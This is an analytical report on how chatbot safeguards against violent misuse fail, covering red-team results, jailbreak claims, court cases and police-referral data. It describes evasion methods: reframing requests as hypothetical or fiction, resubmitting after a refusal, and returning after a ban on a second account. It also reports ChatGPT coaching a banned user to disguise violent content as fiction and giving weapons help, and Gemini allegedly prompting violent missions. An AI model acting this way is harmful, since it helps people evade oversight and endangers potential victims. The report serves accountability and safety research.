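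Both of those tests concerned biological misuse, one of the best-defended subjects. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies, who works on the institute's testing, says that attacks on a single model took about five hours for biological requests and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. He doesn't list the other categories, so the ten-minute figure can't be assumed to apply to violence. He also calls time "a pretty rough metric", but a thirtyfold difference is too large for rough timing to explain. Times also differed between providers, with some models taking about half an hour and others about five hours.

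More capable models are not necessarily better at resisting attacks. In data from a public attack competition, the UK AI Security Institute found that a model's score on a science test accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted them. How much work the company had put into its defences, and on which subjects, mattered more. The institute also found that models answered some malicious requests without a jailbreak.

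Other official assessments are also mixed. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Second key update* summarises the international report's late 2025 finding that safeguards have improved but "remain fragile against sophisticated attacks and complex tasks". The 2026 edition still calls current risk management techniques "fallible", according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* adds that open-weight models are particularly susceptible.

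### What covers guns, explosives and attack planning

The November announcement of Fable 5.2 names only cybersecurity and biology as subjects with strong safeguards. *Behold Mythos!*, an article on the launch of Fable 5, lists classifiers for those two subjects and for chemistry, copying the model's abilities into another model, and building advanced AI. Neither list includes firearms, conventional explosives or planning an attack.

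Requests on those subjects still go through the ordinary safeguards, from trained refusal to account monitoring. A chemistry classifier might also catch some questions about explosives, but Anthropic gives no figure for that. OpenAI's jailbreak tests for GPT-6 Astra do include violence, but a score on prepared prompts doesn't measure how long a determined person would need to get around the safeguards.

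Trained refusal therefore matters more for violence than for biology, and it can weaken from one model to the next. In Anthropic's automated behaviour tests, the model behind Fable 5.1 was somewhat more likely than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it couldn't verify. Anthropic doesn't break that result down by subject, but someone who reframes a question about weapons relies on the same weakness.

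Whether an evasion counts as a jailbreak can depend on what a company means by its safeguards. In June 2026, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have obtained useful information from Fable 5 about subjects including chemistry and explosives. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that this did not demonstrate a jailbreak, because a true jailbreak would have to bypass the model's core safeguards and provide meaningful help. Readers can't tell from screenshots whether the material was useful. If explosives fall outside the core safeguards, Anthropic's statement could be accurate even if the model answered questions it should have refused.

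GAO's result of under 12 hours for each of four chatbots comes closest to measuring the effort that attack planning takes. It isn't comparable with the institute's seven hours, because GAO's investigators were assembling a plan, while the institute's experts were looking for a method that worked across many requests.

Extending the biology approach to violence would be difficult. As the UK institute points out, a subject with few harmless uses is easier to defend. Blocking nearly every question about virology inconveniences fairly few people, but a great many people ask about knives, hunting rifles, public buildings and crimes in the news. Sending blocked requests to a weaker model would also achieve little, because an older model can say where to buy knives just as well. That method makes sense for biology because the danger lies in what only the strongest model can do.

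### From paid experts to ordinary users

A successful expert attack proves that a safeguard can fail, but not how often it fails for everyone else. An estimate of that rate based on expert attacks could be too high or too low.

Testers have advantages that most users lack. In Anthropic's public trial, they knew which answers they needed, and an automated grader immediately showed them whether a reply was detailed enough. Someone trying to build a weapon would have to test the instructions by following them. Most users would presumably give up long before the 27th hour. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal operation it could investigate accounts that kept triggering them and update the system.

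But an ordinary user may need much less than a tester does. All 339 participants Anthropic counted in the public trial passed the first question, but only four (about 1%) passed the eighth, so someone who needs only the first answer is far more likely to succeed than someone who needs all eight. However, the first question may have been the easiest, and the count may leave out people who never passed it. Users can also copy a method that someone else spent days finding, or ask a question that a chatbot answers without any evasion.

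## Court files and reporting on real cases

Some people who got past a chatbot's safeguards were preparing real violence, and parts of their conversations have become public through prosecutors, lawsuits and the press. These records can show how someone used a chatbot over several months, whether a ban stopped them and how the company responded to a warning. A company's admissions and a prosecutor's copy of the chats are strong evidence, but a lawsuit contains only one side's allegations, sometimes from a plaintiff who has never seen the conversations.

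### Tumbler Ridge: the account that OpenAI banned

On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and 11-year-old brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed six people at the local secondary school, five of them children, and shot herself. Global News reports that 27 people were injured.

OpenAI banned Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account eight months before the mass shooting in Canada. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026), the company found the account with systems that scan for misuse, including use that might further violence. OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports that a lawsuit on behalf of a 12-year-old survivor alleges the account was flagged for "gun violence activity and planning". Mother Jones, which has reviewed parts of Van Rootselaar's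 chat history, reports that she had discussed a mass shooting at a real shopping mall in which she was the attacker.

Nobody has published how long the violent conversations went on before OpenAI's systems caught the account. Mother Jones (2026), drawing partly on the Wall Street Journal, reports that staff debated whether to tell the police until company leaders decided that the case did not meet OpenAI's threshold of "credible and imminent" risk.

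British Columbia's government, which is suing OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, describes a sharper disagreement. It alleges that the reviewers who read the chats judged the risk credible and recommended a referral, but leaders overruled them, according to Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman for 'aiding and abetting'*. Both accounts could be largely true, since a reviewer can find a threat credible without seeing any sign that it is imminent. If the province is right, human review worked, and the failure lay in the referral rule or in how leaders applied it. OpenAI's internal messages from June 2025 would probably settle this.

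Altman has since apologised to the town. DW quotes him as saying he is "deeply sorry" that the company didn't alert the police. OpenAI denies the allegations in the victims' lawsuits.

It is hard to know whether a referral would have prevented the attack. The police already knew of Van Rootselaar. They had gone to the home in 2023 after she started a fire. At one point they confiscated guns there and later returned them, though authorities say she used other guns in the attack. She had also been hospitalized involuntarily. A report from OpenAI would have told officers that she had been describing a mass shooting, which might have changed how they saw this history.

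### Tumbler Ridge: the account that OpenAI missed

Van Rootselaar soon returned to ChatGPT through a second account and used it until the day of the attack. OpenAI says it found this account only after the police named her. paNOW's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026) reports the company's statement that she evaded the systems meant to stop banned users from opening new accounts, but OpenAI has not explained how she did so.

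British Columbia alleges that OpenAI held a name, an email address, internet addresses and a general location for both accounts, but those details are not yet public. If they matched, OpenAI should have been able to link the accounts fairly easily. If she used a new email address and a different name, OpenAI would have had to rely on the internet address, which members of a household often share and which can change. Blocking everyone on a banned user's home connection would also block that user's relatives.

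The conversations on the second account are the most detailed public record of trained refusal failing with a user who went on to kill. According to Mother Jones, Van Rootselaar told ChatGPT early on that her first account had been banned, and the chatbot explained why her messages would have triggered a flag and advised her to present violent content as fiction. A classifier that looks for weapons instructions might well not flag that exchange, because it contained no such instructions. A person reading it would have learned that the user had already lost one account for discussing a mass shooting.

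In August 2025 she asked ChatGPT for a scenario in which she attacked a college campus with a particular shotgun. It refused. When she asked again and called the scenario hypothetical, it described the weapon's strengths and estimated the casualties. This is the reframing that Tech Against Terrorism measured, and it took her a few seconds.

Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped “sadistic” school shooter build 3D-printed weapons* (2026) describes another refusal that Van Rootselaar got past, this one without reframing the request. ChatGPT first declined, for safety reasons, to answer a December 2025 question about a 3D-printed rifle accessory and offered only general information about printing materials. When Van Rootselaar submitted the request again, ChatGPT gave advice on the accessory itself. Chatbots generate text partly at random, so the same request can be refused on one try and answered on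 the next. Tech Against Terrorism's testers didn't try again after a refusal, so they would have counted only the first reply.

ChatGPT also answered some of Van Rootselaar's questions without resisting. It complimented a large-capacity magazine she had printed, and when the magazine later developed a fault, it offered to help her fix it. On the day of the attack, she asked when school shootings tend to happen, and ChatGPT replied with published FBI research and well-known examples. A teacher or a reporter could ask the same question. The danger was apparent only from the preceding eight months, and nothing in the reported reply suggests that ChatGPT took them into account.

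British Columbia blames some of this on the Model Spec, OpenAI's written guidelines for its models. The province alleges that under the guidelines ChatGPT was supposed to assume the user's best intentions when the purpose was unclear, and that OpenAI added a firm rule against violence only in December 2025. Assuming good intentions is sensible for most people who ask about guns, but harder to defend for a user who has just described attacking a campus. OpenAI says its released models don't fully follow the guidelines, however, so the text can't prove why ChatGPT gave a particular answer.

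Mother Jones based its account on chat material it reviewed and on several unnamed sources. OpenAI didn't answer its questions. The magazine discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright. The quotations are probably accurate, because they are precise enough that anyone with the full logs could easily expose an invented one. But a reporter selected them from an extensive history, so readers can't tell from them how often ChatGPT refused Van Rootselaar.

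Even the complete ChatGPT logs would show only part of the planning. In October 2026 the FBI arrested a Washington State resident, who has pleaded not guilty, on a charge of conspiring with Van Rootselaar to commit murder. According to the criminal complaint, the two talked daily on Discord, including about weapons and possible targets. The complaint does not mention ChatGPT, but Mother Jones found that several of the same subjects came up in both the Discord and ChatGPT conversations.

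OpenAI told Global News in April that it had improved how ChatGPT responds to distress, how staff assess and escalate threats, and how its systems detect people who return after a ban. Those are the right areas to work on, given what went wrong. No outsider has yet tested whether banned users now find it harder to return.

### What the December order will make public

Much of this should soon be easier to check. On December 3, 2026, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley of the federal court for Northern California refused OpenAI's request to keep the chat records in the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits sealed.

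OpenAI had cited the Canadian police investigation, British Columbia's privacy law and the US Stored Communications Act, which restricts the disclosure of users' electronic messages. CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that Corley found none of these sufficient to justify secrecy. The police had not asked for it, the province opposed it, and OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT. She noted that the press had already reported many of the conversations.

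Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the parties must file largely unredacted versions of the complaints by December 8. Several news reports give that day as the release date, but the deadline does not cover the complete logs, which are in a separate exhibit. The two sides have seven days from the order to discuss what to black out in that exhibit and a further 14 days to file a joint request, so the full logs are unlikely to appear before late December. As of December 5, neither the logs nor the unredacted complaints are public.

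Corley allowed the parties to hide operational guidance on making explosives or other weapons, which is a sensible precaution. Readers of the logs should still be able to count how often ChatGPT refused and how often it changed its answer, and to see how its tone shifted over the months. But they won't be able to judge whether its weapons advice gave Van Rootselaar any uplift, because that advice will be hidden.

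The logs also won't show how OpenAI's systems classified the conversations. Outsiders would need classifier scores, review notes and the signals that might have linked the two accounts. British Columbia's privacy commissioner has been seeking related records since February, including those on OpenAI's policies and practices and on its applications' interactions with Van Rootselaar, and ordered the company to produce them in September. The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reports that OpenAI has asked the province's Supreme Court to review that order.

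### Florida State University: questions that nobody connected

In April 2025 a gunman killed two people and injured six at Florida State University in Tallahassee. Prosecutors have charged Phoenix Ikner with two counts of first-degree murder and seven of attempted murder, and are seeking the death penalty.

The local television station WCTV obtained Ikner's ChatGPT conversations from the state attorney's office, so their origin is clearer than that of most chats in these cases. According to Mother Jones's summary of the station's findings, Ikner had written about suicidal thoughts, asked what happens to school shooters in court, and asked when the student union was busiest. About three minutes before the first shot, he asked how to make a shotgun ready to fire. ChatGPT told him and offered to adapt the answer if he had a different model.

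The case against OpenAI is that no safeguard connected these messages. Most of them are unremarkable on their own. They resemble the questions in the Center for Countering Digital Hate's test, but the test questions came in one conversation, while Ikner's chat history covers about a year. Only account monitoring, or some other memory of earlier chats, could have linked messages that far apart.

Nothing public suggests that OpenAI's monitoring identified Ikner's account before the shooting. OpenAI says it identified an account it believed to be his after learning of the shooting in late April 2025, and then gave the information to the police. Its systems may have flagged individual messages earlier without anyone reviewing the account. The chat logs don't show whether this happened, because they contain only what Ikner and ChatGPT wrote.

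OpenAI has answered that ChatGPT gave factual information available from public sources. It has also argued in court that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The first argument is a fairly strong defense of an answer that might appear in a shotgun's manual, but it doesn't explain why the account went unnoticed. The second does address the account, but its strength depends on what OpenAI's systems had recorded by April 17, the day of the shooting, and the company has not published that.

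By Ikner's last question, human review could not realistically have worked, because a reviewer would have had three minutes to receive the case, read it and reach the police. ChatGPT could have refused to answer, but he might simply have used a search engine instead. Monitoring was more likely to work earlier, when reviewers would have had more time to act, though they would also have had much less reason to be sure of his intentions.

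A Mother Jones reporter later tried something similar, asking ChatGPT in March and April 2026 how to keep a common type of rifle working reliably. The second question also hinted at rapid fire at many targets. ChatGPT gave detailed tips both times and was encouraging the second time. Sport shooters ask such questions too, so it is debatable whether either answer was a failure. Two informal tries are also too few to show much about how often ChatGPT would respond this way.

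More evidence may emerge before the criminal trial, set for June 8, 2027. WTXL's *Accused FSU shooter Phoenix Ikner appears in court for motion hearing* describes a defence request for everything the state holds from its criminal investigation of ChatGPT and its civil suit against OpenAI. Lawyers argued over the request on December 1. The victims' lawsuits are at an earlier stage. *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports that OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss them.

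### Doe v. OpenAI: a ban reversed overnight

A lawsuit filed in San Francisco on April 9, 2026, alleges that OpenAI's staff reversed a correct automated decision. The plaintiff, suing as Jane Doe, says her former boyfriend used ChatGPT to write false psychological reports about her and sent them to her family, friends and business contacts.

Edelson PC's *Complaint* (2026), written by the plaintiff's lawyers, quotes emails between the man and OpenAI. On August 28, 2025, the company told him it was closing his account for activity in a category called "Mass Casualty Weapons". He appealed. Later that day OpenAI replied that it had carefully reviewed the account, was upholding the decision and would consider no further appeals. The next day it told him the closure had been a mistake, apologised and restored his access.

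The man had copied Doe on his correspondence with OpenAI, so she has a good basis for this sequence of events. She has much less evidence about why the company reversed its decision, because she has not seen the chat logs and the emails as quoted contain no explanation.

Doe's lawyers allege that a member of OpenAI's safety team restored an account containing conversations with titles such as "Violence list expansion". Their evidence for those titles is a screenshot that the man sent her around September 25, four weeks after OpenAI restored his access. He may have started the conversations during those four weeks, so whoever reviewed the account in August may not have seen them. Later in the complaint, the lawyers use the same titles as evidence that his behaviour got worse after he regained access.

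The flag may also have misidentified the kind of danger he posed. AI companies generally use terms like "mass casualty weapons" for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The man believed he had discovered a cure for sleep apnea, and the files he listed in an email to OpenAI dealt largely with breathing, smoking and suffocation. A weapons classifier could plausibly have mistaken some of that for research into a toxic agent. If so, restoring his account corrected an error about weapons, even though, according to Doe, he was stalking her at the time.

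Police arrested him in January 2026, and he faced four felony counts of communicating bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon. A court found him incompetent to stand trial. Doe's lawyers say the arrest confirms that the original closure was justified. The charges suggest that he was dangerous, but threatening people with a bomb is different from asking a chatbot how to make a weapon. His account could count as a false positive in a study of weapons requests and a false negative in a study of stalking.

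Doe's other main allegation concerns her own report to OpenAI, which was separate from the flag. On November 13, 2025, she wrote to the company, identified the man as her stalker and asked it to ban him. A support employee replied the next day that the report was "extremely serious and troubling" and that OpenAI was reviewing it. She says she heard nothing more. According to the complaint, on December 31 he used ChatGPT to encode a message suggesting that she had disappeared, and sent it to her and her relatives.

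The report is the stronger part of her case about safeguards, because a named person told OpenAI who the user was and what he was doing, while a classifier has to infer danger from text. OpenAI may have looked into the report without telling her, but if her account of December is right, he could still use ChatGPT more than six weeks later.

Doe's lawyers also make a weaker argument in the complaint. They say OpenAI has a "Mass Casualty Weapons" classifier that it has never publicly disclosed, and infer that such content must be widespread on ChatGPT. Companies also build classifiers for rare but severe harms, so the classifier's existence doesn't show how common the content is. The secrecy does matter, though, because outsiders can't know how often a flag in that category is wrong.

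### Las Vegas, Finland and Miami

Three other cases have thinner public records. In January 2025 a suicidal military veteran blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump International Hotel in Las Vegas. He had used ChatGPT for feedback on explosives and on avoiding surveillance. OpenAI said the chatbot had supplied information already public on the internet and had warned him against harmful or illegal activities. By that account, at least some replies look like hedged compliance. A warning shows that the model detected some risk, but it can't do much to stop someone who has already decided to act.

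In May 2025 a teenage boy stabbed three 14-year-old girls at his school in Finland. Mother Jones cites a CNN report, based on court documents, that he had used ChatGPT for nearly four months to prepare. Finnish authorities counted hundreds of queries, including research on stabbing and on hiding evidence. Account monitoring therefore had many queries to examine, but the reporting describes only his questions, not ChatGPT's replies or any flags. OpenAI has not commented publicly.

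The plaintiffs in Gavalas v. Google, a wrongful death suit filed in March 2026, allege that Google's chatbot Gemini exploited a Florida man's emotional attachment to it and sent him on delusional missions. On one mission, they say, he was armed and close to carrying out a mass-casualty attack near Miami International Airport. They also allege that Gemini later encouraged his suicide. Google responded that its safeguards "generally perform well" but that AI models are not perfect.

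If those allegations are accurate, most of the tests described so far would have missed the problem, because they start with a user who wants help with violence and check whether the chatbot provides it. In Gavalas, the plaintiffs say the chatbot introduced the violent idea. A classifier that checked Gemini's replies would have had a better chance of catching this than one that checked only the man's prompts, which might have contained little to flag.

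### Sorting the cases by type of failure

The table sorts the cases by the four kinds of failure described at the start. The last column covers both automated flags and reports from outsiders. "Unknown" means that the answer can't be determined from public records.

| Case | Harmful reply | Message not flagged | Account not noticed | Warning not acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumbler Ridge, first account | Alleged | Unknown for each message, but the account was flagged | No | Banned, but no police report |
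| Tumbler Ridge, second account | Reported, sometimes after a refusal | Unknown | Yes, OpenAI says it found the account after the attack | No earlier warning known |
| Florida State University | Disputed | Unknown | Apparently, until after the attack | No earlier warning known |
| Doe v. OpenAI | Alleged | Unknown for each message, but the account was flagged | No | Alleged, for both the flag and Doe's report |
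| Las Vegas | Disputed, since OpenAI says replies included warnings | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Finland | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Gavalas v. Google | Alleged | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The column for unflagged messages has the fewest entries, although it covers the only thing the guard-model tests measure. Conversations with ChatGPT leave a transcript and a ban produces an email, but a classifier's scores stay inside the company. So nobody can currently use these cases to check whether the miss rates from labelled test sets hold for people planning attacks.

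The two Tumbler Ridge accounts have separate rows because the safeguards failed at different points. A better referral rule might have changed what OpenAI did about the first account, but it would not have helped with the second unless OpenAI had found that account.

### Why the cases give no failure rate

These cases are public because someone died, police made an arrest or a family sued. Successful moderation rarely leaves such a record. Someone who gives up after a refusal doesn't appear in a court file, and police may never publicise a visit that followed a provider's report. Many failures also stay hidden because the user did nothing with the dangerous material they got. The cases prove that safeguards can fail in particular ways, but they can't show how often.

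The public record shows how many attacks are linked to a chatbot, but not what share of the people planning attacks its safeguards missed. Suppose that 1,000 people planning attacks use each of two chatbots. The first chatbot's safeguards stop 990 of them, and the ten who get through all carry out attacks. The second chatbot's safeguards stop only 500, but 490 of those who get through later abandon their plans for other reasons. Each chatbot would be linked to ten attacks, although the first missed 1% of the people planning attacks and the second missed 50%.

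For the same reason, ChatGPT's frequent appearance in these cases doesn't show that it is less safe than its competitors. Mother Jones reported in April 2026 that ChatGPT had more than 800 million users, so it would probably appear often even if its safeguards were better than average. Threat assessment specialists told the magazine that other companies' chatbots had also featured in urgent cases, but declined to name them.

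Hindsight also makes warning signs, such as Ikner's question about the student union, seem clearer than they were. ChatGPT handles more than 2.5 billion queries a day. If only one in a million asked when a public place was busy, that would be more than 2,500 such questions daily, nearly all of them innocent. Judging whether OpenAI should have noticed Ikner requires knowing how many harmless users also combined that question with suicidal thoughts and an interest in school shooters. That number could be small enough for people to review, but only OpenAI has the data to find out.

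The excerpts from a single user's chats are also selected. Plaintiffs quote the worst replies, reporters choose the most striking ones, and a company under criticism has reason to mention the warnings. The full Tumbler Ridge logs should reduce this problem for one user. A researcher could use them to calculate what share of her violent requests ChatGPT refused, how often a second attempt succeeded, and whether refusals became rarer over time. The results would apply only to one unusually persistent person using the models of 2025 and early 2026.

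The number of lawsuits doesn't measure how often moderation fails either. Tom's Hardware counts 37 US suits over Tumbler Ridge other than British Columbia's, and all 38 concern the same attacker, two accounts and decision in June 2025.

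## Account monitoring, human review and reports to police

When OpenAI's staff reviewed the first Tumbler Ridge account in June 2025, they had to decide whether its owner was dangerous enough to report to police. Such decisions require reviewers to judge a person rather than score text as a classifier does, often with little evidence beyond what that person typed.

### From a flag to a referral

In its April 2026 post on community safety, OpenAI says that after an automated flag, a trained reviewer considers both whether the user has broken the rules and whether they may carry out an act of violence. A novelist who keeps demanding bomb-making instructions breaks the rules but probably endangers nobody. Someone who writes calmly about a grudge and a date may pose a threat without breaking any rule.

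Cases with signs of serious real-world harm go to a more thorough investigation, in which staff assess the overall risk using structured criteria that OpenAI doesn't list. OpenAI says that only a limited subset of cases reaches this stage, and that mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult ones. If the conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk to others, OpenAI notifies the police.

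A banned user can appeal, and OpenAI can restore an account it closed by mistake, but it can't undo giving a user's name to the police. The drawback of a ban is that the company stops seeing what the user writes, unless it recognises the same person on a new account.

### The "credible and imminent" rule

An earlier OpenAI statement, quoted in TechNadu's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed ‘Dangerous’*, said that a small team could ban accounts and that OpenAI might refer a case to the police if reviewers found "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others". O'Leary's February 2026 letter to Canada's AI minister described the test OpenAI had applied to the Tumbler Ridge account as "credible and imminent planning". Read literally, this test requires signs that the user is serious, that an attack is near, and that the user is planning it rather than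 fantasising. A user who described a massacre every evening but never mentioned a date might not meet the test.

OpenAI's staff disagreed in the summer of 2025 about when to report users to police. Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, which relays Wall Street Journal reporting, describes a meeting where investigators, lawyers and other staff reviewed about ten cases to agree on criteria. The investigators wanted to report far more users than the 15 to 30 a year that the company typically referred, while the legal team argued for more privacy.

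In one of the cases, OpenAI had reported a Tennessee high school student who appeared to be planning a school shooting. Staff also debated whether to report a Texas teenager who had role-played shooting his teachers and classmates in hours-long sessions. He had uploaded a map of his school and pictures of himself with a gun, and ChatGPT had continued the role-play. OpenAI's leaders decided not to report him. Employees know of no violence by him since, but that doesn't prove the decision was right, because the company may have been lucky. He had named a target and apparently had a weapon, but he presented it all as fantasy, so reviewers who were checking for planning had a reason not to report him.

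O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had refined its criteria several months before the letter, with help from mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts. Staff can now refer a user who hasn't discussed a target, means and timing if there may still be a risk of imminent violence. The words "credible" and "imminent" remain in the April post, but they now describe a risk rather than planning. This probably lowers the threshold for referral considerably, and it leaves more to the judgement of whoever reads the case.

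New referral criteria affect old cases only if someone reviews those cases again. OpenAI says it would refer the first Tumbler Ridge account under its new criteria. Had those criteria been in force before the attack, a review of old bans might have led the company to report the account in time. Osman (2026), in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*, reports that in March the AI minister, Evan Solomon, asked OpenAI to review every message it had flagged in the past year and reassess whether to refer it to the RCMP, Canada's federal police. The results would also show how much difference the new criteria make, since staff would be applying them to messages they had already judged under the old ones.

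### Users who return, and steps short of a ban

After missing the second Tumbler Ridge account, OpenAI promised to strengthen its system for recognising banned users who return and to prioritise the highest-risk offenders. O'Leary's letter doesn't describe the signals the system uses. Secrecy makes sense because publishing them would help people avoid detection, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the system has improved.

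It makes sense to prioritize the highest-risk users because the company can then act on weaker evidence. Sharing an internet address with a banned user may not justify blocking a new account, but it could justify a human review if the banned user had described a mass shooting.

On October 30, 2026, OpenAI announced changes that are meant to work earlier. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically when someone is fixating on violence or on seriously harming another person. If this happens several times, OpenAI may pause the account. *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will also answer more cautiously when recent chats contain warning signs. ChatGPT can end a chat without waiting for a reviewer, and if it does so by mistake, the user loses a conversation rather than getting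 a visit from the police. But someone whose account is paused could open a second one, just as they could after a ban.

### What Anthropic says about referrals

Anthropic's wording on disclosing data differs between documents. Its privacy policy, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic reports Florida woman’s Claude ‘diary’ threat to shoot up sheriff’s office*, allows the company to disclose data if it believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary to "prevent serious harm to any person or to property". This is broader than OpenAI's rule because it covers property and doesn't require the harm to be imminent. Anthropic's report on government requests uses a narrower standard for emergencies, which is danger of death or serious physical injury.

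These policies set out what Anthropic may do, but not when it will act. In *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, Brinsa (2026) objects that they don't explain who decides, how quickly, or at what threshold. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Narc'd To The FBI After A Korean User Threatened To Bomb* (2026) cites a report in The American Prospect that Anthropic tracks "concerning behavior over time through a person-of-interest process". If so, the company may watch some users for a while before deciding whether to act.

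Two cases give a rough idea of how quickly threats reach the police. On Friday, August 14, 2026, a San Francisco user told Claude that he had bought an AR-15 rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as his target. Anthropic told the police the following Tuesday morning. A spokesperson quoted by Brinsa described this as the safeguards process "working as intended", but four days is a long time if a threat is imminent. In September, automated monitoring flagged a Florida woman's statement that she would "shoot up" a sheriff's office. Human reviewers read it, the company reported her, and she faced a felony charge four days after her first message.

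### The published counts

The number of referrals is the clearest sign that OpenAI's practice has changed. The company says it made more than 200 in the third quarter of 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). At that pace it would make over 800 a year, roughly 27 to 53 times the earlier annual figure. The looser criteria probably explain much of the increase, but ChatGPT's user numbers and OpenAI's detection systems may also have changed. The two figures may not be fully comparable, because the earlier one comes from a press report and the later one from the company.

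Anthropic publishes the number of accounts it bans as a single total for all kinds of violation. Its totals are available for late 2024 (Anthropic, 2025) and early 2025 (Anthropic, 2025). No AI Lockout's *Public Data. Public Sources*, a third-party site, quotes the company's figures for late 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI also report emergency requests, in which the authorities ask for a user's data. OpenAI's figures come from its report for late 2025 and, for 2026, from its *Trust & transparency*.

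| Company | What the figure counts | Period | Number | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Referrals to police | Typical year, as of mid-2025 | About 15–30 | Mint |
| OpenAI | Referrals to police | July–September 2026 | Over 200 | Rijo |
| OpenAI | Emergency requests received | July–December 2025 | 10, with data disclosed in 1 | OpenAI |
| OpenAI | Emergency requests received | January–June 2026 | 28 | OpenAI |
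| Anthropic | Bans for any reason | July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | Anthropic |
| Anthropic | Bans for any reason | January–June 2025 | 690,000 | Anthropic |
| Anthropic | Bans for any reason | July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | No AI Lockout |
| Anthropic | Emergency requests received | July–December 2025 | 0 | Tom's Hardware |

Anthropic reversed about 1,500 of 36,000 appealed bans in late 2024, 1,000 of 35,000 in early 2025 and 1,700 of 52,000 in late 2025, or about 3% to 4% each time. These percentages aren't error rates, because most banned users never appealed and some who did may have lost even though the ban was wrong. They also can't be used to judge bans for violence in particular, since many of the bans may have been for spam or fraud.

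Anthropic's report for late 2025 lists zero emergency requests, which are requests that police send to the company. The report doesn't count referrals, which Anthropic makes to police on its own initiative, so it doesn't show whether the company reported anyone.

None of these disclosures includes the most useful numbers, which are how many accounts the systems flag for violence, how many of those a person reads, and how many bans and referrals follow. They also omit the time from flag to report and the share of referrals that police found justified. Rijo notes that OpenAI doesn't break down its 200 referrals by country, type of threat or outcome. The company does publish exact totals in other areas, such as the 126,597 reports it made to the US clearing house for child exploitation in the first half of 2026.

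OpenAI says its referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots, and links to two news stories as support. One is about a farmer in Brazil accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil. The authorities held him for 54 days and released him on August 13 with an electronic tag. That puts the start of his detention around June 20, so OpenAI must have reported him before the quarter in question. His lawyer denies his guilt and argues that OpenAI handed over only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies. If true, that is a serious omission, because investigators would need the replies to tell whether ChatGPT had suggested any of the plans. The other story is about cyberstalking in Florida. Neither story is strong evidence about the other 200 or so cases.

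OpenAI has promised to publish a Community Safety Report every six months, which may provide better data. The first is due in early 2027 and will cover the second half of 2026. OpenAI has promised "relevant data" but has not committed to publishing any particular count.

### Why most flagged users are harmless

False alarms swamp correct flags for accounts just as they do for single messages, and human review only partly corrects this. Suppose that a chatbot has 100 million users and that 100 of them are planning violence. All the figures in this example are illustrative. An automated detector has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1%:

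- Planners flagged: 100 × 0.90 = 90
- Other users flagged: 99,999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 100,000

Only about one flagged user in 1,100 is planning anything. Human reviewers then read every flagged account, with a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 1%:

- Planners referred: 90 × 0.80 = 72
- Other users referred: 100,000 × 0.01 = 1,000

Human review raises precision from 0.09% to 6.7%, but the police still visit about 14 harmless people for every planner. The process also misses 28 planners, 10 because the detector never flagged them and 18 because a reviewer dismissed them.

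The provider can loosen or tighten either stage. The table changes one at a time, using invented error rates for each setting.

| Setting | Accounts to review | Planners referred | Others referred | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100,000 | 72 | 1,000 | 6.7% |
| Looser detector (95% recall, 0.5% false positives) | 500,000 | 76 | 5,000 | 1.5% |
| Stricter detector (70% recall, 0.01% false positives) | 10,000 | 56 | 100 | 36% |
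| Looser review (90% recall, 3% false positives) | 100,000 | 81 | 3,000 | 2.6% |
| Stricter review (50% recall, 0.1% false positives) | 100,000 | 45 | 100 | 31% |

If the company lowers its detection threshold, it finds four more planners but also reports 4,000 more harmless people and has to read 400,000 more accounts. Relaxing its referral criteria instead would let it find nine more planners while reporting 2,000 more harmless people. With these numbers, a company that wanted to miss fewer planners would do better to relax its referral criteria, as OpenAI has done, than to lower its detection threshold. Different error rates could reverse that. Even with relaxed criteria, reviewers can't refer the ten planners whom the original detector never flagged.

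The number of harmless people a company is willing to report to police is a tighter limit than staff time. At ten minutes per account, 100,000 reviews would take nearly 17,000 hours, or about eight people working for a year. The looser detector would need more than 40 people, which a large company could still afford.

The example probably overstates the reviewers' accuracy, because people flagged by the detector have usually written something alarming and are harder to clear than users picked at random. The share of referrals that are correct also depends heavily on the base rate, which nobody knows. With 1,000 planners among the 100 million users, 42% of referrals would be correct, but with ten planners, fewer than 1% would be.

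OpenAI's real process is evidently far more selective than the example, which produces almost 11 referrals per million users. OpenAI made about 200 referrals in the quarter from a service with more than 800 million users, or about one per 4 million. Even if every referral was a mistake, OpenAI can't have wrongly reported many more than 200 people in that time, but it could have missed many more than that.

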